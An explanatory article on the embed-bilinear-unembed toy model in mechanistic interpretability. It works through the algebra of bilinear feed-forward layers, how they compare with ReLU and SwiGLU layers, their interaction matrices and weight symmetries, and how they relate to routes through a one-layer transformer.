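# Toy models of the MLP pathway in transformers: the embed-bilinear-unembed model in interpretability research

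## The feed-forward path of a transformer and the small model that stands for it

The embed-bilinear-unembed model is a toy model, a small neural network that some mechanistic interpretability researchers study in place of the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Researchers in this field try to work out which computations a trained network performs. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and researchers have found them harder to interpret than the rest. The toy model has a linear map into a vector space, one layer that multiplies two linear maps of its input together, and a linear map out to a score for each possible answer. It keeps the outline of a feed-forward layer but leaves out the component that prevents exact algebraic analysis.

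### From tokens to logits

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the steps from tokens to logits in a form that later work on bilinear layers builds on.

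A transformer first turns each token into a vector using the embedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The vector has a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons). An attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can receive information from the vector at an earlier noun. A feed-forward layer transforms each position's vector separately. It maps the vector to a wider hidden layer, whose units are called neurons, applies a nonlinear function there, maps the result back down and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits.

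The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. With a stream of width d, an attention layer ordinarily has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights. The feed-forward layer has one matrix going up to width 4d and one coming back down to d, or 8d² weights, which is two-thirds of the 12d² total.

### Weights, activations and features

The weights of a network are the entries of these matrices, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the vectors it computes for a particular input. Most recent interpretability work starts from activations. Researchers run a model over a large body of text, record the vectors at some layer and look for patterns in them, often with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable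 weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, object that such methods describe which features are present without explaining how the network formed them or how they affect later computation. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also raises the concern that a dictionary fitted to one collection of text may behave differently on inputs from outside it.

The simplest example of the alternative, reading the weights, is a transformer with no layers, which only embeds a token and unembeds it. If E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix, the whole model is the product UE, a table with one column for each current token and one row for each possible next token. Each entry is how much the current token raises or lowers the next token's score. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another,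 such as "Obama" after "Barack". Computing the table requires no input text, and the table is valid for every input.

Researchers are usually looking for features, whether they start from weights or from activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If a model has a direction for "this text is in French", the dot product of that direction with the residual-stream vector at a given position measures how strongly the feature is present there. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) presents this picture as a first approximation to how networks are organised, and it is best treated as a working assumption.

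Networks also seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must take directions that overlap with others. In a plane, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart. To show how scarce dimensions are, Elhage and colleagues note that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. One hypothesis is that the number of features could grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, although Sharkey noted in 2023 that nobody had yet observed this.

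Overlapping directions cause interference, an unwanted effect of one feature on the reading of another. If one of the three features in the plane is present with strength 1, the dot product with each of the other two directions is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5, even though neither of those features is present. The harm depends partly on what the next layer does with this false reading, and the common types of feed-forward layer handle it differently.

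### Three kinds of feed-forward layer

The input vector x has width d. The matrices L and R each map x up to a hidden width h, and the matrix D maps the hidden layer back down. The symbol ⊙ is the elementwise product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last two columns of the table show a single hidden unit. In the first of these columns, the unit's rows of L and R give 2 and −3, respectively; in the second, they give −2 and −3.

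| Layer | Formula | Unit's value for 2 and −3 | Unit's value for −2 and −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with ReLU | D·ReLU(Lx) | 2 | 0 |
| SwiGLU | D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | −5.28 | 0.72 |
| Bilinear | D(Lx ⊙ Rx) | −6 | 6 |

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many earlier transformers use GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. A standard layer has no matrix R, so the first row doesn't use the −3. Swish, or SiLU, is the function z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. SwiGLU belongs to the family of gated linear units (GLUs), which compute two linear maps of the same input, apply an activation function to one and multiply the results elementwise. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the activation function. It is called bilinear because the product is linear in each of its two arguments.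 Here both arguments are the same vector x, so the output is quadratic in x.

Large models today mostly use SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making feed-forward layers more efficient to run, describes it as the most widely adopted gated unit in modern language models and lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. The bilinear layer's formula differs from SwiGLU's by one function on one branch. In the table, the two layers nearly agree when L gives a positive number, with SwiGLU returning −5.28 and the bilinear layer −6. When L gives a negative number, SwiGLU almost closes the gate, while the bilinear layer returns 6.

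The same difference affects how each layer handles interference. ReLU turns a false reading of −0.5 into zero, and Sharkey cites this ability to remove small amounts of interference as a reason networks with elementwise activation functions can tolerate superposition. A bilinear layer has no threshold. If both maps give a false reading of −0.5, their product is 0.25, and D passes that on.

Bilinear layers are older than the transformer. Sharkey credits Mnih and Hinton (2007) and Dauphin and colleagues (2016) with introducing them, in different forms, and Pearce and colleagues point to bilinear models for image recognition from 2015 onwards. In 2020 Noam Shazeer compared the performance of gated units in transformer language models and found the bilinear layer competitive at roughly 120 million parameters. Sharkey's 2023 note made the case for using the layer in interpretability research by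 showing that linear operations and a three-way array of numbers are enough to describe it completely.

### Why the 2021 framework left feed-forward layers out

Elhage and colleagues mostly analyzed transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main tool was path expansion, which rewrites a transformer's output as a sum with one term for each route from input to output. This works because applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so the unembedding can be applied to each one separately. Attention is not fully linear, because it weights positions through a softmax, but if that weighting is held fixed, each head's output is a linear function of its input vectors. The logits of a one-layer, attention-only transformer therefore split into the direct path UE plus one term per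 head.

An elementwise activation function prevents this expansion. If a neuron receives 3 from the current token's embedding and −2 from an attention head, ReLU(3 − 2) is 1, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3. The neuron's output therefore can't be split into fixed shares from the two routes, and no single matrix can replace "apply L, apply ReLU, apply D" for all inputs.

The weights on either side of the activation function can still be interpreted. In a one-layer model, the product LE gives how strongly each token drives each neuron, and UD gives the effect of each neuron on each logit. Elhage and colleagues described both products, but connecting them requires knowing what each neuron responds to. They made little progress on this except for neurons about 5% of the way through a model's depth, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

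Sharkey gives a mathematical reason for the omission of MLP layers, which is that nobody could linearise them. Elhage and colleagues also gave a more practical reason, which is that they had much less success in understanding MLP layers, and they called the gap a major weakness of their work. A bilinear layer removes the mathematical obstacle, but the expanded expression can still be too large or tangled for a person to follow. Only experiments can show whether bilinear layers are also easier to understand in practice.

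To check the algebra on the same neuron, suppose its row of L again receives 3 from the embedding and −2 from the head, and its row of R receives 1 and 4. The bilinear unit's value is (3 − 2)(1 + 4) = 5. This expands to 3 + 12 − 2 − 8, where the terms come, in order, from pairing embedding with embedding, embedding with head, head with embedding, and head with head. Sharkey derived the corresponding expression for a whole one-layer transformer, and its feed-forward part falls into the same four groups.

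### The toy model

Take away the attention heads and only the first group is left, the one in which the embedding feeds both L and R. With an unembedding at the end, this is the toy model:

logits = U·D[(L·E·x) ⊙ (R·E·x)]

For example, in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to recognise digits cropped from Google Street View photographs of house numbers. The input x is a list of pixel brightnesses instead of a token, and the network has ten possible answers.

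| Matrix | Role | Shape | Size in the street-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Embedding: input to model vector | d × n | 128 × number of pixels |
| L and R | The two input maps of the bilinear layer | h × d | 256 × 128 each |
| D | Output map of the bilinear layer | d × h | 128 × 256 |
| U | Unembedding: model vector to logits | K × d | 10 × 128 |

Here n is the length of the input, d the width of the model, h the hidden width and K the number of possible answers. Given an image, E reduces the pixels to 128 numbers. L and R each produce 256 numbers from these, and the layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry. D maps the 256 products back to 128 numbers, U converts those into ten scores, and the highest score is the model's answer. Apart from the embedding, the network has 99,584 weights.

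Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used about 73,000 greyscale images for training and 26,000 for validation. They chose a moderately difficult dataset that requires the bilinear layer but not a large network. A linear model is not enough for it, as it would be for MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset of handwritten digits.

They also left out biases and normalisation layers to make the analysis easier. Biases are constants that a layer adds to the outputs of its linear maps. Omitting them loses little generality, because appending a fixed 1 to the input lets the ordinary weights supply these constants. Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer uses it. Omitting it is a bigger departure from real transformers, because the scale factor changes with every input. Elhage and colleagues also omitted normalisation, arguing that it can be merged into the neighbouring weights,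 apart from the variable scale factor.

The toy model comes in two versions. In a transformer the feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the embedded input also reaches the unembedding directly. Including this skip connection gives

logits = U(Ex + D[(L·E·x) ⊙ (R·E·x)]) = UEx + UD[(L·E·x) ⊙ (R·E·x)]

The term UEx is the same direct path that makes up the whole of a transformer without layers. The version without a skip connection lacks this linear term, and without biases as well, it is purely quadratic. Doubling the input then multiplies every logit by four, and reversing the sign of every input value leaves the logits unchanged. With the skip connection, the linear term changes sign when the input does, so an input and its negative can produce different logits.

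Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe their street-number network as an embedding, a bilinear layer and an unembedding and mention no skip connection, which points to the first version. Pearce and colleagues list the same three parts for their models of handwritten digits and clothing images. Sharkey's expression for the one-layer transformer does contain the direct path, and without its attention heads it reduces to the second version. (As printed, his equation lacks the factor U in front of the feed-forward terms. They need it, because the layer's output reaches the logits only through the unembedding.)

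The second version is therefore a one-layer bilinear transformer without attention or normalisation. This is the most direct sense in which the toy model stands for the feed-forward path. In a deep transformer, the layer's input also includes contributions from every earlier layer, and later layers transform its output before it becomes a prediction, so an analyst has to discover what the input and output directions mean. In the toy model, the inputs are pixels or tokens and the outputs are named answers, so the meaning of both is already known.

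## What the embed-bilinear-unembed model computes

Each logit of the toy model is a quadratic function of the input. In the street-number network, every pair of pixels has a fixed weight for each digit. A digit's score is the sum, over all pairs, of that weight times the two pixels' brightness values. The weights follow from the matrices E, L, R, D and U in a few steps of algebra, and the formula gives the exact score for every input.

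### One hidden unit

Let l be a hidden unit's row of L and r its row of R, and let x be the vector that the bilinear layer receives. The unit multiplies two dot products:

(l·x)(r·x) = xᵀ(l rᵀ)x

Here l rᵀ is the outer product of the vectors l and r, a square matrix with the entry lᵢrⱼ in row i and column j. For any square matrix M, the quadratic form xᵀMx is the sum of Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j.

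If l = (1, 1) and r = (1, −1), the unit computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Both rows of the outer product are (1, −1), so the quadratic form is x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂². The middle terms cancel, leaving x₁² − x₂². For x = (3, 2), the product of the dot products is 5 × 1 = 5, and the quadratic form is 9 − 4 = 5.

Every row of an outer product is a multiple of r, so its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is one. Breslow (2026) points out in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that a layer could instead give each hidden unit a full matrix, but that storing these matrices would take too much memory for a wide layer. In the street-number network, a full matrix would take 16,384 numbers per unit, while l and r together take 256.

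### One matrix for each answer

The matrix D adds up the hidden units with different weights for each output. Output k of the layer is therefore

xᵀ(Σₘ Dₖₘ lₘrₘᵀ)x

where m runs over the hidden units. The matrix in brackets is the interaction matrix of output k. Stacking the interaction matrices of all the outputs gives a three-way array, the bilinear tensor:

Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₘ Dₖₘ Lₘᵢ Rₘⱼ

The entry Bₖᵢⱼ is the weight of the product xᵢxⱼ in output k. Sharkey originally defined the tensor without D, with one slice per hidden unit, while Pearce and colleagues usually multiply D in. In the street-number network, the tensor has 128³ (about 2.1 million) entries. The 98,304 weights in L, R and D determine all of them, so the network can run without constructing the full tensor.

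The layer's 128 outputs have no obvious meaning, but the ten logits do. Each logit is a weighted sum of the layer's outputs, with weights from one row of U, so the same weighted sum of interaction matrices gives the matrix for that logit. This works for any direction in the output space, including a direction that a researcher has found by other means. On the input side, the layer receives Ex instead of the raw pixels, and (Ex)ᵀM(Ex) equals xᵀ(EᵀME)x. If x now stands for the pixels, the whole model without a skip connection is

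logitₖ = xᵀQₖx, with Qₖ = Eᵀ(Σⱼ UₖⱼBⱼ)E

The street-number network thus amounts to ten square matrices, one per digit, with a row and a column for every pixel.

When the input is a single token, its vector has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, so only that token's diagonal entry in Qₖ affects the logit. The model is then a lookup table from current token to next token, like the transformer without layers. The off-diagonal entries matter only when more than one entry of the input is nonzero, as with pixels, or in a full transformer after attention has added information from other tokens to the vector.

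### Only the symmetric part counts

Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ affects the output. *Weight-based Decomposition* derives this from the fact that xᵀMx is a single number and so equals its transpose, xᵀMᵀx. Replacing M with its symmetric part, Q = ½(M + Mᵀ), therefore leaves the output unchanged. The remainder, A = ½(M − Mᵀ), changes sign when transposed, so xᵀAx equals its own negative and must be zero.

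In the example above, both rows of M are (1, −1). Averaging M with its transpose gives Q = diag(1, −1), the matrix with 1 and −1 on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries, which produced the cancelling terms, are now zero.

As a second example, if l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the unit computes x₁x₂. The outer product of l and r has a single 1, in the top right corner, and symmetrising splits it into ½ in the top right and ½ in the bottom left.

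A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions that it only stretches or flips. These are its eigenvectors, and the stretching factors are its eigenvalues. For x₁x₂ the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). In these terms,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For x = (3, 2) this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6, the product of 3 and 2. In general, the product of two inputs is a quarter of their squared sum minus a quarter of their squared difference. Each hidden unit has the same structure. Its symmetrised matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(l·r + |l||r|) and ½(l·r − |l||r|), where the bars denote length. One is positive and the other negative unless l and r lie along the same line. Pearce and colleagues use eigenvectors of whole interaction matrices to look for features in trained models.

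Attention heads also use bilinear forms, but there the antisymmetric part can affect the result. A head evaluates xᵀMy with vectors x and y from different positions, and swapping them can change the value. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) therefore studies both the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in trained language models.

Each quadratic function corresponds to exactly one symmetric matrix, so once the model's matrix is symmetrised, its entries can be calculated from the model's outputs alone. The diagonal entry Qᵢᵢ is the output when input i is 1 and the rest are 0. For two different inputs i and j, 2Qᵢⱼ is the output when both are 1, minus the two outputs when only one of them is 1. For x₁x₂, these three outputs are 1, 0 and 0, so Q₁₂ = ½. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues base tensor similarity, their measure for comparing networks, on the general version of this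 correspondence, called polarisation.

### Different weights, same function

Functions correspond to symmetric matrices, but they don't determine the weights, because many changes to the weights leave every Qₖ the same. The table lists the changes that can be made within the hidden layer. The last row involves the order of the hidden units, and every other row involves one unit's vectors l and r and its column of D.

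| Change | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Standard with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap l and r | Same function | Different | No r |
| Multiply l by α and divide r by α | Same function | Different | No r |
| Multiply r by α and divide the column of D by α | Same function | Same function | No r |
| Multiply l by α and divide the column of D by α | Same function | Different | Same function if α is positive |
| Reorder the hidden units in L, R and D together | Same function | Same function | Same function |

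Here α is any nonzero number, and "different" means different in general. Breslow proves the entries for swapping and for rescaling l against r. With an activation function σ on one side, a swap would leave the output unchanged only if σ(a)b = σ(b)a for all a and b, which forces σ to be essentially linear. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes how r and D can still be rescaled against each other in gated layers. For layers with a single input map, *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) shows that ReLU allows positive rescaling, while smooth functions such as GeLU allow none.

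The bases between the linear maps are also arbitrary. For any invertible matrix G, replacing E with GE, L with LG⁻¹ and R with RG⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because each G⁻¹ cancels the G next to it. The same applies between D and U. These two changes of basis are independent unless the model has a skip connection, which also sends Ex straight to U and so requires the same G in both places. Normalisation restricts the choice further. For standard transformers, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses only orthogonal changes of basis in the residual stream (rotations and reflections, which preserve a vector's length). The hidden layer has no such freedom, because the elementwise product depends on which coordinates the network multiplies together.

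Comparing raw weights can therefore be misleading. The first example's l and r, written as one list, are (1, 1, 1, −1). Swapping the two vectors gives (1, −1, 1, 1), which computes the same function but has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original. Reversing the sign of both vectors also preserves the function, but gives a cosine similarity of −1. Changing the unit's entry in D from 1 to −1 reverses the function's sign but leaves the list unchanged, so the cosine similarity is 1. For this reason, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues object to comparing weight matrices directly. They allow that it can work within a single training run, where updates don't arbitrarily reshuffle the units, but it fails across separately trained models.

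Other changes also preserve the function. A network can compute x₁x₂ with one hidden unit, or with two, where one has l = r = (1, 1) and an output weight of ¼ and the other has l = r = (1, −1) and an output weight of −¼. So the function does not determine even the number of hidden units. In the street-number network, U and D together have 34,048 weights, but without a skip connection they affect the logits only through their product UD, which has 2,560 entries.

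A theorem rules out further ambiguity for some tensors. The formula for B is a sum of products of three vectors, known as a canonical polyadic decomposition. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives the Kruskal condition, under which the vectors in such a sum are unique apart from their scale and order. With h hidden units, the k-ranks of the three factor matrices must add up to at least 2h + 2. A matrix's k-rank is the largest k for which any k of its vectors, one per hidden unit, are linearly independent. With U folded in, the street-number network can reach at most 10 + 128 + 128 = 266, and the condition requires 514. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that more ambiguity exists. Even a unique decomposition of B would still allow the swaps, because the function determines only B's symmetric part.

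### Limits of a quadratic function

The toy model can multiply two inputs together but has no term that multiplies three. Suppose the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 1 or −1, and a network has to give a positive score when their product is 1 and a negative score when it is −1. No quadratic function can do this, even with linear terms and a constant. If the score always had the right sign, multiplying it by x₁x₂x₃ and averaging over the eight possible inputs would give a positive number. But that average is zero for a constant, a single input or a product of two inputs, and so for any weighted sum of them. A second bilinear layer raises the degree to four and removes this particular obstacle.

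The lack of a threshold lets interference through, and it also means that each bilinear unit adds something to the logits for almost every input. A ReLU neuron without a bias outputs zero on half of the input space, so it can contribute nothing for a whole class of inputs. A bilinear unit's output is a polynomial, which cannot be zero throughout any region, however small, unless it is zero everywhere. The output is zero only where l·x = 0 or r·x = 0, and other units have to cancel any unwanted contributions elsewhere.

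In the purely quadratic version, f(−x) = f(x) and f(ax) = a²f(x) for any number a, so the brightness of an image affects the model's confidence but never its answer. Suppose only two digits are plausible and their logits differ by 0.5, so the model assigns 62% to the leading one. Doubling the image's brightness raises the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%. A black image, with every pixel at zero, gives ten equal probabilities. A skip connection adds a linear part, UEx, which subtraction isolates because f(x) − f(−x) = 2UEx. Scaling the input by a multiplies the linear part by a and the quadratic part by a², so the skip connection dominates for small inputs and the bilinear layer for large ones.

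Each Qₖ has the form EᵀMₖE, where Mₖ is a d × d matrix, so its rank is at most the embedding width d. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 1,024 inputs, each Qₖ has about a million entries, but with d = 128 its rank is at most 128. If E maps a change in the image to zero, that change affects none of the ten scores, and here there are at least 896 linearly independent changes of that kind. The hidden width h separately limits the rank to 2h, because each hidden unit contributes at most two nonzero eigenvalues, but here 2h is 512, so the embedding's limit is the lower one.

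### Biases and linear terms

A constant input removes some of these restrictions. If the two maps of a hidden unit have biases b and c, the unit computes

(l·x + b)(r·x + c) = (l·x)(r·x) + c(l·x) + b(r·x) + bc

Pearce and colleagues call the parts of this expression the interaction, linear and constant terms. In an ordinary layer, a bias adds only a constant before the activation function, but here it also creates linear terms. The whole expression becomes a single quadratic form again if we append a 1 to the input, so that x becomes x′ = (x, 1), and append b to l and c to r. The unit is then a product of two dot products, so the derivation above applies.

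For example, (x₁ + 2)(x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂ − x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. The symmetric matrix for the extended input (x₁, x₂, 1) is

| | x₁ | x₂ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| x₂ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −½ | 1 | −2 |

The top left block contains the quadratic coefficients. Each linear coefficient is split equally between the last row and the last column, and the corner contains the constant. A skip connection fits the same format, with half of row k of UE added to both the last row and the last column of the matrix for logit k. Both versions of the toy model can therefore be written as one symmetric matrix per logit. Reversing the sign of x can now change the output, because the appended 1 keeps its sign.

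(The general formula in Pearce and colleagues' paper contains a misprint. They start with biases b₁ and b₂ but append b₂ to both weight matrices, and the first should be b₁. Used as printed, the formula would turn the example into (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).)

Many tasks don't need the constant term. If inputs are either 0 or 1, x² equals x, so a purely quadratic model can represent linear terms. It can compute "x₁ and x₂" as x₁x₂, and "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" as (x₁ − x₂)². It can't compute "not x₁", which is 1 − x₁, because its output for an all-zero input is always zero. With intermediate values such as grey pixels, x² is only a rough substitute for x. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out biases did no harm in most of their experiments, and report that training often fails to use the flexibility biases add.

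They describe one exception, a task from a public interpretability challenge in which a classifier labels an image of a handwritten digit "true" if it closely resembles one particular image of a 1 or that image's photographic negative. A squared dot product suits this task because it is large for a strong match of either sign, and a single eigenvector was enough to compute the similarity. The model also needed a cut-off to turn the similarity into a yes or no, and its biases provided one in the form of a negative constant. Without biases, the model relied on other quadratic patterns in the training data, which didn't generalise well.

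### Sharkey's comparison with a ReLU layer

Sharkey's 2023 note argues that this algebra makes it easier to understand how a layer builds new features from old ones. He writes both kinds of layer as a linear map whose outputs another vector adjusts. For the hidden layer with ReLU,

ReLU(Lx) = m(x) ⊙ Lx

where the "modifier vector" m(x) has a 1 for each neuron with a positive input and a 0 for the others. For any elementwise activation function, each entry of m(x) is the neuron's output divided by its input. Sharkey objects that this is circular: finding the modifier requires running the layer, and the layer's computation is what the modifier was supposed to explain. In a bilinear layer, (Lx) ⊙ (Rx), the modifier is simply Lx, which is linear in the input. If the input is a sum of features, the modifier is the sum of what each feature contributes.

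A bilinear layer's output is therefore a sum over pairs of features, with no term that depends on three or more. Sharkey calls such layers "additively pairwise nonlinear" and standard ones "fully nonlinear". When an output is a sum over pairs, the output for three features together equals the sum of the outputs for the three pairs minus the sum of the outputs for the three single features. This can fail for a ReLU neuron. If the neuron receives 1, 1 and −1 from three features, its outputs are 2, 0 and 0 for the pairs and 1, 1 and 0 for the single features, so the predicted output is 0, but the actual output is 1. If a bilinear unit receives the same values through l, and 1, 2 and 3 through r, its outputs are 6, 0 and 0 for the pairs and 1, 2 and −3 for the single features. The predicted and actual outputs are both 6.

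The argument shows that features' contributions to a bilinear layer can be separated exactly for all inputs, which is not possible for a ReLU layer. The charge of circularity is less convincing. A ReLU neuron's modifier follows a simple rule, since it depends only on whether a linear function of the input is positive, and calculating Lx for a bilinear layer also requires an input. The main difference is that a bilinear modifier, unlike a ReLU modifier, is a sum of separate contributions.

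The argument also doesn't show that a person could understand the separate contributions. With 1,000 features, there are 500,500 pairs for every output, counting each feature paired with itself, and an analyst still has to find the features first. Sharkey assumes that researchers can understand large linear maps, and says that the whole field would be in trouble otherwise. Calling Lx the modifier and Rx the thing it modifies is also arbitrary, because swapping l and r leaves the function unchanged. Sharkey presents this part of the note as speculative and leaves it to experiments to show whether it is useful.

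The exact result also applies only to layers without an activation function. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) tested whether quadratic terms can approximate standard layers. For 36 feed-forward blocks, including blocks from GPT-2 and a Llama model, it measured how much of the output variance the best linear map misses and how much of that a low-rank bilinear layer could recover. In one Llama block, the linear map missed 61% of the variance and the bilinear layer recovered 0.4 percentage points. In another, the linear map missed 53% and the bilinear layer recovered 7.8 points. In GPT-2's most nonlinear blocks, the bilinear layer recovered at most 0.8 points. A bilinear layer of higher rank might recover more, but these results count against treating a trained standard layer as roughly quadratic, even when its formula contains a product, as SwiGLU's does.

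## Why researchers put a bilinear layer in place of a standard one

Interpretability researchers can learn about language models from the algebra of a quadratic layer only if the layer has some connection to real transformers. They justify the substitution by claiming that the toy model corresponds to actual routes through a transformer, that its middle layer closely resembles those in current language models, and that transformers with bilinear layers predict text almost as well as standard ones. Researchers can settle the first claim with algebra, but the other two are matters of degree, and most of the evidence on performance comes from small models.

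### Routes through a one-layer transformer

Sharkey worked through a transformer with one attention layer, one bilinear layer and no normalisation. At a given position, let e be the current token's embedding and a the sum of what the attention heads add to it. The bilinear layer receives x = e + a, and the model's output is

logits = U(x + D[(Lx) ⊙ (Rx)])

Replacing x with e + a and multiplying out gives six groups of terms. The last column counts the terms for a model with 12 attention heads if we list each head separately.

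| Route | Contribution to the logits | Terms with 12 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ue | 1 |
| Attention | Ua | 12 |
| Token with token | UD[(Le) ⊙ (Re)] | 1 |
| Attention with token | UD[(La) ⊙ (Re)] | 12 |
| Token with attention | UD[(Le) ⊙ (Ra)] | 12 |
| Attention with attention | UD[(La) ⊙ (Ra)] | 144 |

The division between the two mixed groups is arbitrary because swapping a hidden unit's rows of L and R moves part of one group into the other without changing any output. Only the sum of the two groups is therefore meaningful. Merging terms that differ only in the order of L and R reduces the 169 feed-forward terms to 91.

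A small example shows what the mixed terms add. Suppose a model has to give a positive score after "very good" and "not bad" and a negative score after "very bad" and "not good", and a head always passes on the previous word with the same weight. Without a feed-forward layer, the score is one number for the current word plus another for the previous word. The scores of "very good" and "not bad" then have the same total as those of "very bad" and "not good", because each pair of phrases contains the same four words. The task requires the first total to be positive and the second to be negative, so it is impossible without a feed-forward layer. A single bilinear unit can do it if its row of L gives 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and its row of R gives 1 for "very" and −1 for "not" in the head's output, because the product then has the right sign in all four cases.

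The head in this example has a fixed attention pattern, and the whole expansion treats attention patterns in the same way. Written out, the heads' contribution is

a = Σₕ Vₕ(Σⱼ wₕⱼeⱼ)

where eⱼ is the embedding of the token at position j, wₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to that position, and Vₕ is a matrix of the head's own weights. The matrices E, Vₕ, L, R, D and U are the same for every text, but the attention weights wₕⱼ are not. A researcher can therefore read off what a head would contribute if it attended to a certain word, but needs further analysis to find out when it does. A head without a fixed pattern could even solve the "not bad" task alone, by adjusting its weights to the current word.

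Some researchers remove this obstacle by changing the attention layer too. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use bilinear attention, which has no softmax and computes the weight between two positions as the product of two ordinary attention scores. Each score is linear in each of the two positions' vectors, so the product of two scores has degree four. Multiplying by the content that the head moves gives degree five. A bilinear layer after the attention doubles the degree to ten, and the one-layer transformer becomes a polynomial in the embeddings, with no quantities that an analyst has to hold fixed.

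### One token and many tokens

The toy model on its own has no attention, so with a single token as input it contains only the direct and token-with-token routes and reduces to a lookup table. With the skip connection, the table, which has one column for each current token, is

T = U(E + D[(LE) ⊙ (RE)])

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, T has 2.5 billion entries. An analyst can compute any column from the weights and list the tokens with the largest entries.

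The table also shows that the bilinear layer does little here. The expression in the round brackets is a matrix of the same shape as E, so a transformer with no layers and this matrix as its embedding would produce the same logits as this model for every token. The same is true with ReLU or SwiGLU in place of the product, because any function of a single token amounts to assigning that token a new vector. Experiments on single tokens therefore can't distinguish a bilinear layer from a standard one. In a full transformer, this route has slightly more effect, since the attention heads receive the original embedding while the direct prediction can use the modified one.

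The correspondence becomes much closer if the toy model receives several tokens at once. Its input is then the one-hot vector of the current token, followed by one vector for each head, which is the attention-weighted sum of the one-hot vectors of the positions that head attends to. With 12 heads and 50,000 tokens, this input has 650,000 entries. If the embedding matrix is [E, V₁E, V₂E, …], the embedded input is exactly e + a, and the toy model with a skip connection gives the same logits as a one-layer bilinear transformer with a fixed attention pattern and no normalisation. The entries that link two different tokens in each logit's interaction matrix now matter, and they include all the mixed and attention-with-attention terms. Toy models trained on images are also more relevant than they may seem, because an image, like the input after attention, has many nonzero entries.

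The toy model matches a transformer's routes exactly for one layer, but the match weakens with depth. Sharkey leaves the expressions for two or more layers "as lengthy exercises for the reader". Even with the attention patterns fixed, each bilinear layer doubles the degree of the polynomial, so 12 layers give degree 4,096. Logan Riggs (2026), in the discussion of *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, says that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2022 to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different order. Riggs expects the same approach to fail for bilinear transformers because the number of terms grows too quickly. An analyst of a deep model therefore needs some way to avoid listing the terms.

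### Resemblance to SwiGLU

Bilinear and SwiGLU layers, which differ only by the Swish function, belong to a single family, because Swish has a general form with an adjustable number β:

Swish_β(z) = z/(1 + e^(−βz))

Current models normally set β to 1. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), a theoretical paper on efficient transformers, points out that setting β to 0 gives z/2, while a very large β gives something close to ReLU. With β at 0, SwiGLU is therefore a bilinear layer with its output halved, and doubling D removes the factor of one half. SwiGLU thus lies between a bilinear layer and a gated layer with ReLU (ReGLU). Pearce and colleagues use this relationship to convert a trained SwiGLU model gradually into a bilinear one.

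Bilinear and SwiGLU layers share some behaviour that a standard ReLU layer lacks. A ReLU neuron never has a negative output, so it can only push the residual stream one way along its column of D. A unit that multiplies two linear maps can push it either way, depending on whether their signs agree. The outputs also scale differently with the input. If a unit's two maps give 2 and −3, doubling the input multiplies a bilinear unit's output by 4 and a SwiGLU unit's by about 4.5, while an active ReLU neuron's output only doubles. A result about standard layers that depends on one-way outputs or proportional scaling may fail for SwiGLU, and a bilinear model can be a better place to check it.

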